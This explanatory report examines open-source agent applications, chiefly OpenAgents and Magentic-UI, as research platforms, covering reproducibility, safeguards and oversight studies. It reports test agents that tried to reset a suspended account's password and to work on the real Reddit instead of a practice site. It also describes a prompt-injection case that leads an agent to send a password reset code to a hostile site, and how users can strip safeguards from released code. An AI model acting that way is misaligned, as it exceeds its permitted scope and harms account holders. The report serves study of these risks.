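# Open-source agent applications as research infrastructure: benefits and risks of release

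## What is published when an agent application is open-sourced

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model takes in text and images and puts out text, so other software has to turn its output into clicks and keystrokes, keep a record of earlier steps and call the model again for the next one. Engineers call this software the scaffold, or harness. A scaffold with an interface that a non-programmer can use is an agent application. Since at least 2023, laboratories and individual programmers have released such applications as open source, under licences that let anyone read, run, change and redistribute the code.

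Researchers who study how people and agents work together want open-source agent applications because they can examine how the programs work. Releasing an application also gives a working agent to anyone who wants one without safeguards. The size of the benefit and the risk depends on which parts of the product the publisher releases.

### Four layers and one shuttle seat

Suppose a traveller asks a browsing agent, which operates a web browser by clicking, typing and reading pages, to book a seat on Friday's 8:15 shuttle to the airport. The scaffold opens the shuttle company's site, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the request and the steps so far. The model returns one action, such as a click on the date field. The scaffold performs the click, takes a new screenshot and repeats the loop. If a cookie banner blocked the click, the model can see the banner in the new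 screenshot and try something else. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for a browsing agent it launched that January, OpenAI first trained the model to read screens and click the right buttons, then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach it to correct errors and handle unexpected situations.

The agent pauses for the traveller twice. When the site requires a login, the traveller takes over the browser to type the password. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, Operator's successor captures no screenshots during this takeover. The second pause comes before the payment, when the agent waits for approval. An action guard is a check that holds an action until the user approves it, and a design has a human in the loop if a person can approve, correct or take over during the task. Many products also display a trace, the record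 of the agent's plan, actions and screenshots.

Four layers of the product took part in that booking, and each gives its owner different powers.

- **The model** chooses the actions. Its maker decides through training which requests it refuses, and can withdraw it. A customer who rents access sees only what goes in and what comes out.
- **The scaffold** determines what the model sees, which tools it can call and which sites are off limits. Whoever holds this code can log every screenshot and click, and can delete any check written into it.
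- **The user interface** sets how much of the trace the traveller sees, how the approval request reads and whether there is a pause button.
- **The hosted service** consists of the company's servers and accounts. Its operator can watch for abuse across all users, ban one of them, or close the product.

One company seldom controls every part of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) maps who controls each part of a set of prominent agents. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates, runs on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to the customer. No developer has much control over the outside tools and sites an agent uses, and none of them owns the shuttle company's web page in the example.

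The division into layers matters for release because safeguards also belong to particular layers. For Operator, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful tasks, blocked some websites at the system level, added a "watch mode" that pauses work on sensitive sites when the user looks away, and reviewed use after launch for abuse. If such a product were open-sourced, recipients would get the site blocks and watch mode as code they could edit. Refusals would depend on the model they connected, and the release would not include the company's abuse review.

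### Open source, open weights and how common either is

Open-sourcing an agent application normally means publishing the scaffold and the interface. Publishing the model's weights, or trained parameters, is a separate step taken by the model's maker, and it lets others run the model without the maker's servers. If an open scaffold uses a rented model, the company providing the model can still refuse requests, keep logs and cut off the user's account. If the weights are also open, users can run the whole application on their own machines without involving anyone else.

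Among widely used agents, even the scaffold is usually closed. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 of them as of 31 December 2025 and found 23 fully closed. The other seven published their scaffold: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Alibaba's MobileAgent, WRITER and the agent builder from n8n. An open scaffold is little evidence of open weights or of safety features. Google and OpenAI run their own proprietary models underneath theirs, and Alibaba MobileAgent and n8n had no documented way for a user to stop a running agent, though anyone who can program could add one to the published code.

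The figure of seven in 30 describes prominent products, not agent software in general. The AI Agent Index included only agents that people could use off the shelf without programming skill and that had some mark of importance, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a developer worth at least a billion dollars. This excludes small projects, most academic prototypes and anything that became popular later, as OpenClaw did in early 2026. The Index's website still presents the 2025 edition as current, so there is no newer count on the same basis.

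### What researchers can do with the code

Researchers wanted shared software before language-model agents existed. In October 2019, the US National Science Foundation sponsored a workshop in Pittsburgh where 27 participants discussed the future of "intelligent agents", which then meant mostly dialogue systems and voice assistants like Siri. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop, Toward User-Oriented Agents*, Eskenazi and Zhao (2020) complained of "a shortage of shared platforms" comparable to OpenAI Gym, a common toolkit for testing learning algorithms. They wanted a platform that newcomers could treat as a black box, for example to test a better speech component in an otherwise unchanged system. Others could adjust some parameters, which Eskenazi and Zhao called translucent use, or make large changes to existing components without rebuilding the whole system, which they called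 transparent use.

A closed commercial agent permits less than the shallowest of these, since an outsider cannot swap any component. This limitation is apparent in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, a study of two such products in which Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people attempt tasks with Operator and Manus. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Manus scored 20.8 points higher than Operator for making slides and 10.8 points lower for planning a holiday. But Manus shows a detailed running log in a persistent workspace while Operator has a sparse chat window, and the products differ in many other ways, so nobody can tell which feature affected the scores. The gaps are also uncertain because only nine to 13 people attempted each task with each product. The closed products were still adequate for the study's purpose, which was to find usability problems rather than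 their causes.

To find a cause, an experimenter has to change one feature and hold the rest fixed, as the user study in *Human Tool* (2026) did. Both groups had the same model and model settings, interface, memory, logging and domain tools, and the same limits on time and turns. The only difference was whether the system could call on the person for help as it calls on any other tool. This comparison required control of the scaffold but not open weights, since both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

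Researchers can also have difficulty getting a log of what an agent did. Shome and colleagues documented the participants' side thoroughly, with screen and audio recordings, questionnaires and interviews. But Operator often froze without an error message while trying to reach slide-making websites, and some participants blamed their own settings. The researchers could only suggest that the sites' defences against bots were responsible. A log from the scaffold might have shown the cause. Even organisations that pay for ChatGPT agent did not get such a log. According to OpenAI, the compliance records included conversations but not individual agent actions.

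Access to code also helps researchers catch their own mistakes. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examines an earlier finding by the same team that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The team withdrew the finding because the more likely explanation was a 60-second timeout in its own software, which recorded slow answers as connection failures. An outsider could not have found the timeout if it had been inside a vendor's closed scaffold.

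Researchers also need to be able to keep using a fixed version of an application. OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 on a model based on GPT-4o, and four months later OpenAI (2025) announced a replacement based on its o3 model. In July, OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, according to an update to *Introducing Operator* (2025), and it has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI also discontinued its Atlas browser. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days' notice that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026. A team repeating the study by Shome and colleagues today could not obtain the version of Operator used in it.

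Researchers can also build their own experimental platform. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes one on which an experimenter sets a chat agent's instructions, tone and response length, while the software records participants' deletions and pauses as they type. The team had not begun collecting data when they described it. A private platform gives its builders all the control they need, but other teams cannot use it unless the builders share the code. Teams can instead share an open agent application such as Magentic-UI, which its makers designed for studying human oversight.

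Many researchers do not see openness as urgent. Most of those interviewed for *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026), who work in human-computer interaction (HCI), preferred proprietary models. Several had tried open models and abandoned them because they performed poorly or answered slowly, and delay changes how participants perceive a system. Many also felt that reproducibility matters less in their field, where a paper often aims to show that a new kind of system can work at all. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of papers from the field's main conference, treats reliance on proprietary models as a threat to reproducibility. Giving reproducibility less weight seems fair for a prototype, but much harder to justify for a claim such as "this approval screen makes people catch more errors", which designers elsewhere will want to rely on. The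 interviewees' preference also concerns models, so it does little to weaken the case for an open scaffold.

### Reproducing a result and replicating it

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) defines reproducing a result as getting it again from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicating it as asking the same question with new data and getting a consistent answer. In a user study, a second team reproduces the result by running the original analysis on the original logs, and replicates it by having new participants do the tasks.

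Computing papers do not always follow this usage. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. It now describes a reproduced result as "Different team, same experimental setup". That seems to cover a new team running the original software on new participants, which the Academies would call a replication.

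Publishing the application helps most with replication. Reproduction also needs the participants' logs and the analysis scripts, which are separate files and may contain private material. A public link to code doesn't guarantee that the code runs, either. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) looked at 85 software-engineering papers that experimented with language models. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed at first inspection to supply complete materials. Only five of those had materials complete enough to execute, and the team could reproduce two of them partly and none fully. The team left out papers without OpenAI models, so we can't tell from this result whether studies using open weights would have done better. The papers were also not user studies.

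The hosted model is the part of an agent application most likely to become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that, a month after the original measurements, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight hosted model variants that the study rechecked. One of the four was gemma3:12b. Google publishes its weights, so another laboratory could still download and run a copy, though not on the service that the study had measured. If a fully closed model were withdrawn, other laboratories would have no copy to download.

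### Three kinds of harm

OpenAI planned Operator's safeguards by distinguishing problems that start with the model, a website, or the user. This distinction also applies to open releases, because removing a safeguard has very different consequences in each case.

An agent can simply make a mistake, such as booking a shuttle for the wrong Friday. OpenAI ran Operator's model without mitigations on 100 prompts resembling everyday requests and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that having the agent ask users for confirmation cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent.

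An outsider can also hijack the agent, usually through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. In an example from OpenAI, an agent looking for a restaurant reads a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a hostile site. A sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach, limits the damage from such an attack. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 agents in the Index. ChatGPT Agent worked on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, whereas an open application runs wherever its user installs it, possibly on a computer that holds the user's own files.

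Finally, the user may intend harm. Agent code is clearly dual-use, meaning that the same code can serve legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a program that books one shuttle seat can also book every seat under false names. In OpenAI's internal tests, Operator refused 97 percent of requests for illicit activity, and the blocked sites and the abuse review provided further safeguards.

Users and publishers both want to prevent agent errors and hijackings. A traveller has no reason other than impatience to remove a confirmation screen that prevents a wrong booking, and open code lets outsiders find and fix weak safeguards. But a user who intends harm has a reason to remove these safeguards, and access to the source code makes that possible. The remaining protections are those the user can't change, mainly the refusals and monitoring of a hosted model. If the model's weights are open, the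 monitoring is gone too, and the user can try to train away the refusals.

How much harm a release causes also depends on whether such a user could have managed without it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Two nearly identical browsing agents released a few years apart could carry very different marginal risks, depending on what was already free to download.

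## OpenAgents, the 2023 release of a complete agent application

OpenAgents was an early attempt to publish a whole agent application as open source, including the interface, server code and agents. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, built it with Salesforce Research and other partners. The lab opened a free online demo on 8 August 2023 and released the code on 13 October, according to the project timeline copied on Trendshift's *OpenAgents* page. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence.

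The OpenAgents demo ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, and the lab has long since moved on to other projects. The release is old enough to show what happens to a research platform in the years after its launch.

The application had three agents. The data agent wrote and ran Python and SQL code to analyse files that users uploaded. The plugins agent could call more than 200 outside services, such as Klarna for shopping and Wolfram Alpha for calculation, and could choose among them by comparing the user's request with their descriptions. The web agent operated the user's own Chrome browser through an extension.

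### How a request reached the browser

*OpenAgents* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) divides the application into a user interface and a language agent. The interface is the web page that people see and the server behind it. The language agent consists of a model, a set of tools and the environment where actions take effect. The agents follow ReAct, a prompting method in which the model reasons in writing before each action. A parser then turns the action into a form the computer can execute.

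The web agent consisted of two agents, a chat agent and a navigation agent. XLANG Lab's *Design* page gives the example of a user who wants to know what people think of a film. The chat agent turns the question into an instruction to search for comments on that film and picks a starting page on IMDb, a film website. That page opens in a new window, and the navigation agent takes over. At each step it receives the task, its previous actions and the page's HTML, the code that describes the page's contents. Operator, by contrast, worked from screenshots. The navigation agent returns brief reasoning and a single action, such as a click on element 223, which the extension passes to Chrome through an interface meant for debugging web pages. When the navigation agent reaches the comments, it sends the page and a history of its actions to the chat agent, which writes the reply.

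If a request is ambiguous or has several parts, the chat agent breaks it into subtasks and sends them to the navigation agent one at a time. The user can comment between subtasks, and the model receives those comments along with the earlier actions and results. Xie and colleagues expected this division to let developers improve each agent independently. The design resembles the platform Eskenazi and Zhao had wanted, since a researcher could test a new navigation agent without changing the chat window.

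### The case for release

The OpenAgents team had worked for years on translating ordinary language into code when OpenAI announced a code interpreter and plugins that did much the same thing in a product. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing XLang* (2023), the researchers could not get access to these tools to try out their own improvements, so they decided to build open ones. Xie and colleagues argued more generally that outsiders could not examine, evaluate or improve OpenAI's models and application code because the company kept them closed.

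Open agent software did already exist. The team's objection was that most of it came as a package for programmers or ran in a command line, where users type instructions into a text-only window. Xie and colleagues compared OpenAgents with nine open projects and with ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid service, as they stood in September 2023. These rows from their comparison give the idea:

| System | Interface | Can be hosted online | Tools | Web browsing |
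|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | Command line | No | 15 | Yes |
| Open Interpreter | Command line | No | 1 | No |
| Agents | Web page | Yes | 11 | Basic only |
| OpenAgents | Web page | Yes | 200 or more | Yes |
| ChatGPT Plus (closed) | Web page | Yes | 500 or more | Yes |

OpenAgents was the only open project with every feature on the list. But its builders drew up the list, and nothing on it measures whether an agent finishes its tasks. The comparison supports only the claim that nobody else had yet combined these features in an open application for people who do not program.

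Xie and colleagues also wanted such people as users for scientific reasons. Researchers usually tested agents on prepared tasks, often on simulated websites. A public application would attract people with needs of their own, and the team planned to record their interactions and feedback to evaluate agents. They modeled this plan on Vicuna Arena, a public site where users evaluated chatbots.

The web agent was less accessible than the argument implies. In *Web Agent Setup*, XLANG Lab told users to install the extension, allow pop-ups and, each time the agent started on a new page, open Chrome's developer tools, a panel most people never see. These steps required no programming, but they would have put off many of the people the team hoped to reach.

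### What real users exposed

The public demo exposed problems that benchmarks had left out. Outside services crashed mid-task, and the software had to either retry or return an error message. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors, appeared without warning, and advertisements changed the layout of pages. Changes to websites also make user studies hard to repeat. Users lost patience and stopped answers halfway. The team added a time limit on calls to outside services, buttons to stop and retry, and an instruction telling the chat agent never to restart an interrupted browsing task.

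Speed also mattered. Chatbots hide delay by streaming, which means displaying words as the model produces them. This is harder for an agent because the same stream can contain a sentence for the user, the name of a tool or the input to that tool. The team wrote a parser based on a pushdown automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between states and uses a stack of symbols as memory. Each incoming character can change the state, and the state determines whether the text belongs on the screen or in a tool call. Xie and colleagues argue that more accurate research methods could still give users a worse experience because they were slow. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of it and no counts of the other failures.

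The OpenAgents team often found it hard to tell whether a failure came from the model or from their own code, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to do research on such a platform. When a user could not download a file that a plugin had generated, for example, the fault lay in the application and was not evidence about the agent's ability. The chain of components was long and the model's behaviour was unstable, so even adjusting a prompt was difficult.

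Shome and colleagues could not explain why Operator froze because they had no access to its code. The builders of OpenAgents had full access to their own code and still struggled to explain failures. Besides open code, a platform for experiments needs logs that separate the model's output from what the parser, the browser and outside services did with it.

### What the team wrote about harm

The main text of the paper treats harm as something users might do to the server. It says that some instructions in the prompts defend against attacks, such as a user asking for a program that loops forever. The appendix prints the prompts, and the one for the data agent tells the model to refuse malicious code, including code that could crash the system, delete files, leak sensitive information or open network connections. The team also filtered the generated code and ran it in a container, a form of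 sandbox.

The printed prompts for the web agent have no such refusal clause, although this agent could act on other people's websites. The paper's examples include posting to Twitter and submitting a Google form. The prompts include no instruction to ask for approval before posting or submitting, and Xie and colleagues describe no action guard. The text of each web page also goes straight into the prompt, with no warning to ignore instructions it might contain. Neither the 2023 paper nor its later conference version has a section on misuse. XLANG Lab did tell users in its instructions that results could be unpredictable and that the team took no responsibility for losses.

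OpenAgents relied on users to supervise its browsing agent. Xie and colleagues ran the agent in the user's own browser partly because people could watch and interrupt it there. They contrasted this with OpenAI's "Browse with Bing", which ran on a remote server where users could hardly see or control it. The OpenAgents browser extension showed the agent's plan and steps beside the page and had a red stop button. The argument for visibility is reasonable, but a person's everyday browser is usually signed in to email, shops and social media, so a mistaken or hijacked agent can act on those accounts before anyone presses the button. OpenAgents isolated the code that its data agent wrote, but it ran its browsing agent where errors could do the user the most harm. An isolated browser, which Magentic-UI later adopted, exposes only the accounts that the user signs in to there.

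The release probably added little for someone who wanted to do harm. AutoGPT could already browse the open web for anyone comfortable with a command line, and the OpenAgents team credits an existing open-source browser extension, from Taxy.ai, among the projects that made its work easier. OpenAgents mainly added convenience, which would have helped a curious beginner more than someone planning a spam campaign. It also accessed its models through the companies that made them, so those companies' limits on harmful requests still applied. On the public demo, however, requests normally went out under the lab's own accounts with the model companies. The lab was therefore best placed to notice an abusive user, but the paper does not describe any monitoring for abuse.

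### The conversations the team recorded

The plan to learn from real users was partly successful. In the Conference on Language Modeling version of *OpenAgents*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report 10,000 conversations with 56,000 messages from 7,832 registered users. That is about 1.3 conversations per registered user, which suggests that many people tried the demo once and left. Conversations averaged 5.6 turns, the same as the number of messages per conversation, so a turn here must be a single message, and the average conversation had about three exchanges. The agents used a tool 1.95 times per conversation on average, counting a profiling tool that started automatically whenever someone uploaded data.

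The figure of "over 35,000 conversations (35%)" ending within two turns is evidently wrong, because the total was 10,000. The intended number was presumably 3,500.

These statistics describe only activity. The paper does not report how often the agents completed what people asked, how satisfied users were or which tasks failed, although the team recorded conversations for evaluation. The team also appears not to have released the conversations, so other researchers cannot work out the answers. It had good reason to be cautious, because the notice in XLANG Lab's *Tutorial* told users that the team might collect and analyse their conversations for research to improve its agents, but did not mention sharing them with anyone else. A team that wants to publish such records has to ask users for permission from the start and plan how to remove private material.

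### Who keeps a platform running

An agent application depends on many things that its publisher does not control. The OpenAgents demo needed paid access to models, servers, accounts with outside services, a browser extension compatible with the current version of Chrome, and LangChain, the fast-changing library the team had built its agents on. It also needed staff, and about 15 researchers and developers had been working on the project full-time since late March 2023, with gifts of money and computing from Google, Amazon and Salesforce. Even so, the lab had to limit each person's use of the demo, and it apologised for the strain on its servers when the demo reached 3,000 users in October 2023.

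OpenAgents was not maintained for long. What's Trending in AI's *OpenAgents* (2026) page dates the last code change to 18 November 2024. Updates to the Chrome extension stopped much sooner. The Chrome Web Store's *XLang Web Agent* (2023) listing gives its last update as 9 August 2023, one day after the demo opened, and ExtScope's *XLang Web Agent* page shows the same version still available in June 2026, with about 540 users.

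Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / xlang-ai/OpenAgents issues and pull requests*, a list of problems reported by users, shows the decline in more detail as of early 2025. Users could not sign in to the demo, and one noticed that the repository lacked some of the plugins the project had mentioned. Another reported that OpenAgents had trouble with the latest version of LangChain and submitted a fix, which was still awaiting a decision more than a year later. The project had closed many reports with the label "stale".

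Two of the reports concerned security. One user found that anyone could get around the restriction on uploaded file types by renaming the file, and that report was still open after about a year. The project closed the other, titled "Security Issue", as stale within about two months. Outsiders were looking for weaknesses in the open code, but a discovery protects other users only if a maintainer accepts and releases a fix.

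In April 2024 the lab released OSWorld, an environment for testing agents on open-ended tasks in real computer operating systems, according to its home page (XLANG Lab, 2023). It later published OpenCUA, an open framework for agents that operate computers. With OSWorld the group returned to prepared tasks, which other laboratories can run without recruiting users. Academics advance their careers far more by publishing new papers than by repairing old software, which probably explains much of the neglect of OpenAgents, although the team has not given its reasons.

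Other people took an interest in the code, and by June 2026 the repository had 4,837 stars and 531 forks, which are copies that users make to change the software or keep it. These numbers don't show how many studies or products came from the forks.

The code is still available, unlike Operator's. A laboratory with a good programmer could install the old libraries, connect a current model and replace the plugins that no longer work. It would have to work out how to host open-weight models on its own, because the project's link to those instructions was still empty in 2025. The licence thus preserved access for programmers, who already had other open tools. The team had built the interface for people who needed somebody else to host it, and no licence obliges anyone to do that.

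## Magentic-UI, an agent application built to study human oversight

OpenAgents depended on users to watch its browsing agent, but its builders reported nothing about how well people did this. Human supervision is the main subject of Magentic-UI, an agent application that Microsoft Research released on 19 May 2025. It can browse the web, run code and work with files. The user can edit its plan, take over its browser and approve or reject risky actions. *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* (Microsoft Research, 2025) describes it as a prototype for researchers who study how people can oversee agents. The code is under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

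*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025), the project's technical report, argues that the agents of the time were too unreliable to work alone but could still be useful if a person stepped in at the right moments. The team expects people to remain necessary as agents improve, because somebody has to resolve unforeseen ambiguities and keep control of decisions. But supervision takes time, and a person who has to check everything might as well do the task. The team therefore looked for ways to involve users that require little of them.

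### The orchestrator and its team

Magentic-UI grew out of Magentic-One, a team of agents that the same laboratory released as open source in November 2024. Magentic-One worked autonomously. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, made a plan and instructed four other agents, which operated a browser, read files, wrote code and ran it.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes two records that the Orchestrator kept. The task ledger held known facts, facts still to find, educated guesses and the plan. The Orchestrator answered five questions in the progress ledger each round: whether the request was satisfied, whether the team was repeating itself, whether it was making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction to give that agent. If the team stalled for more than two rounds, the Orchestrator reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote a new plan.

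Fourney and colleagues also tried a simpler orchestrator without the ledgers. Performance fell by 31 percent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and sometimes running code. The simpler version also lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions, so the ledgers alone may not account for the drop.

Magentic-UI keeps this structure and adds the user as a member of the team. Its Orchestrator has a planning mode and an execution mode, and it cannot start executing until the user accepts the plan. In planning mode, the Orchestrator first asks a question if the request is unclear. It can search the web and look up earlier plans before it drafts a new one. A plan is an ordered list of steps, each with an agent's name, a title and details in ordinary English. For a request for a spreadsheet of recent papers on a topic, the plan had two steps. The browsing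 agent would find the papers and collect their details, and the coding agent would write the file.

In execution mode, the Orchestrator repeats a short loop:

1. It fills in a progress ledger for the current step, which records whether the plan needs revision, whether the step is complete, and which agent should do what next.
2. If the plan needs revision, it returns to planning mode, drafts new steps and waits for the user to accept them.
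3. If the step is complete, it moves on to the next one, or writes the final answer if none remain.
4. Otherwise it sends the instruction to the chosen agent and starts again when the result comes back.

The standard team has four other members. WebSurfer operates the browser. It can take several actions for each instruction, then returns a screenshot and a list of what it did. Coder writes and runs short programs and can correct a failed one up to three times. FileSurfer finds documents, converts them to text and answers questions about them. UserProxy represents the user. Developers can add more agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

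The Orchestrator chooses among the agents by reading a short description of each. The user's description states that the user can use the same browser but cannot write code, and it instructs the Orchestrator to do its best with the other agents before asking the user for help. A few sentences of English therefore control how often the application interrupts the user. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording by informal trial because they had no data on when best to interrupt someone.

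Because the scaffold is open, an outside laboratory could write two versions of the description and compare how people perform with each. Magentic-UI also saves the conversation, the user's interactions, and regular snapshots of the team's internal state in a database on the user's computer, so researchers can examine this record when a task fails.

### Six ways to involve the user

Mozannar and colleagues list six mechanisms for involving a person: co-planning, co-tasking, action approval, answer verification, memory and multitasking. They illustrate these mechanisms with an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work.

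Co-planning happens before the agents act. Users can edit, add, delete or reorder steps in the proposed plan, or type a comment and let the Orchestrator revise it. The employee, for example, reads the plan, corrects the booking link and specifies the pick-up point. A misunderstanding is easy to fix at this stage and much harder to fix after the agents have acted on it for several minutes. Users may also know things that the agents do not. In another of the team's examples, the agents plan to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own shop officially sells it.

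The team wrote plans in ordinary language so that people could check them. A plan written as a program could include branches and parallel steps, but few users could read it. But an accepted plan in ordinary language controls the agents only loosely. The median plan had just two steps on three of the team's four benchmarks, so one step can cover many clicks. Mozannar and colleagues also found that agents often did more within a step than its description called for.

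Co-tasking means sharing the work once execution has begun. The browser appears next to the conversation, and the employee can see each action before it happens. If the employee prefers another seat, clicking in the browser pauses the agents and gives the employee control. The Orchestrator can also hand over control, for example when a CAPTCHA blocks the agents or the requested shuttle is full.

The application asks for approval before a risky action, such as paying for the seat. Afterwards, the employee can check the answer by opening the trace, which groups actions and screenshots by step, or by asking a follow-up question. If answering it requires more browsing, the Orchestrator drafts a new plan.

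Magentic-UI's memory consists of saved plans. After a successful booking, the employee can ask a model to read the whole record, including any corrections, and write a plan for next time. The employee can then rerun the plan or attach it to a similar request. Microsoft Research reported that recalling a plan could be around three times faster than generating one. The application does not save personal details or preferences.

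Multitasking lets the employee start other tasks while the agents book the shuttle, and a red marker shows which sessions need input. Mozannar and colleagues consider multitasking central to the value of imperfect agents, since a person can start many of them with little effort and finish whatever they leave undone. But they acknowledge that human attention limits how many agents one person can manage. Someone who answers requests from five sessions will probably read each one less carefully. Running time can help that person decide which session to check first, because on one browsing benchmark the median successful task took 114 seconds and the median failed task took 237.

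### One booking through the action guard

Agents can do alarming things even when nobody is attacking them. While Fourney and colleagues were developing Magentic-One, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. The agents kept trying until the site suspended the account, then attempted to reset its password. In other tests, agents identified a practice site as a copy of Reddit and tried to work on the real site instead, but network restrictions blocked them.

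Magentic-UI checks every action before carrying it out. The developer has labelled each type of action as never, maybe or always irreversible. Scrolling is labelled "never", so when WebSurfer scrolls down the shuttle timetable, the action goes ahead. Uploading a file is labelled "always", so if the booking site requires a copy of the employee's staff pass, the application asks for the employee's approval before uploading it.

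Clicks are harder to classify because one click may open a calendar and another may spend money. Their label is "maybe". When WebSurfer proposes to click "Confirm booking", the action guard sends the proposal and the history of the task to a language model that acts as a judge. The prompt asks whether the action could

- affect the user's safety or security in the real world,
- cause changes that are irreversible or hard to undo,
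- affect data, privacy or the state of the system in a significant way, or
- affect other people or organisations.

A single yes means the action needs approval. The prompt includes purchases, emails and submitted forms as examples, along with an instruction to require approval when unsure. The judge should therefore answer "YES" to the booking click, and the employee can then accept or reject it. It should answer "NO" to a click that opens the calendar, so the agents continue without interrupting the employee.

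The labels save time because the judge checks only doubtful cases, but an action mistakenly labeled "never" would go through unchecked. The judge can also make mistakes, and the history it reads may contain text from a hostile web page, so an attack that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge. Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often the judge misses a risky action or flags a harmless one. A laboratory using Magentic-UI for experiments on approval would have to measure both rates first to separate the judge's errors from the participants'.

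Users who distrust the judge can set the guard to require their approval before every action. They are then the only safeguard and have a great many requests to read.

### How much a simulated user helped

Mozannar and colleagues ran their evaluations in April and May 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. Without a user, Magentic-UI running on OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 42.5 percent of the questions in GAIA's test set, compared with 80 percent for the leading system at the time and 92 percent for people. Magentic-UI was more competitive on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites, where it completed 82.2 percent of the tasks. Browser Use, an open-source browsing tool, had a reported score of 89.1 percent.

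These tests left out human involvement, the part of the application that mattered most to its builders. To measure its value, the team ran the agents on GPT-4o with 162 questions from GAIA's validation set and had a language model play the user. The simulated user could comment on the plan, and the agents could ask it for help when they got stuck. If the agents gave no final answer, the simulated user gave one.

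The team tried two such users. One ran on o4-mini, which was stronger than GPT-4o at many tasks. The other ran on GPT-4o, like the agents, but had side information, namely the solution plan a human had written for each question. The task counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Completed | Tasks out of 162 | Asked the user for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | 49 | – |
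| With a user run by a stronger model | 42.6% | 69 | 4.3% of tasks |
| With a user holding side information | 51.9% | 84 | 10% of tasks |

Microsoft Research presented the rise from 30.3 to 51.9 percent as a 71 percent improvement and as evidence that "even lightweight human feedback" can help. The rise is too large to be luck, but it is less clear that feedback caused it, because the user with side information supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks.

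Eighteen percent of 162 is about 29 tasks, and the total gain was 35. If all 29 answers were correct, and the agents alone would have failed all of those tasks, the simulated user's own answers would explain about 83 percent of the gain. The solution plans given to the user also usually contained the answer. The team had tuned the prompt so that the user would only give hints, but the user still revealed the answer in 6 percent of the tasks that the agents did finish, or about eight more tasks. Together, the supplied and leaked answers could account for the entire gain.

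This is the most sceptical calculation consistent with the figures. At the other extreme, all of the supplied answers were wrong and the gain came entirely from better plans and timely hints. The truth is probably in between. The simulated user often had access to the answer, so many of its answers were probably right, and the agents would probably have failed most of the tasks they could not finish even with help. The team could resolve the question by reporting how many of the 29 answers were correct and how the agents did on the other tasks. It published its experiment code, so another laboratory could also rerun the test to find out.

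Someone who already knows the answer has little reason to give the task to an agent, although it would still be a form of human involvement if they supplied it.

The result for the user run by the stronger model is easier to interpret in one respect, because this user had no solution plans. The agents asked it for help in only about seven tasks but completed 20 more tasks with this user than alone. At least 13 of the additional successes must therefore come from its comments on plans, answers it supplied, or chance variation between runs. Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often this user supplied the final answer.

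A simpler way to get help from a stronger model is to run the agents on it. Magentic-UI on o4-mini scored 42.5 percent without any user, almost the same as GPT-4o agents with an o4-mini user. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of GAIA questions, but it suggests that the second experiment may have measured the value of a better model more than the value of oversight.

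Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time, while the simulated users had to wait for a request. But simulated users can also help an agent more than real ones do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared the two on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that partly inspired the Magentic-UI experiment. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers, who volunteered more information and complained less. Zhou and colleagues warn that these findings may not hold for web or research tasks.

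*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026), a similar comparison with participants from four countries, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Success rates with simulated users were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones. GAIA was hard for GPT-4o, so the bias in the Magentic-UI experiment could run in either direction, and "lower bound" is a guess. The Magentic-UI team watched 12 real users work with the application but did not measure whether they made the agents more accurate.

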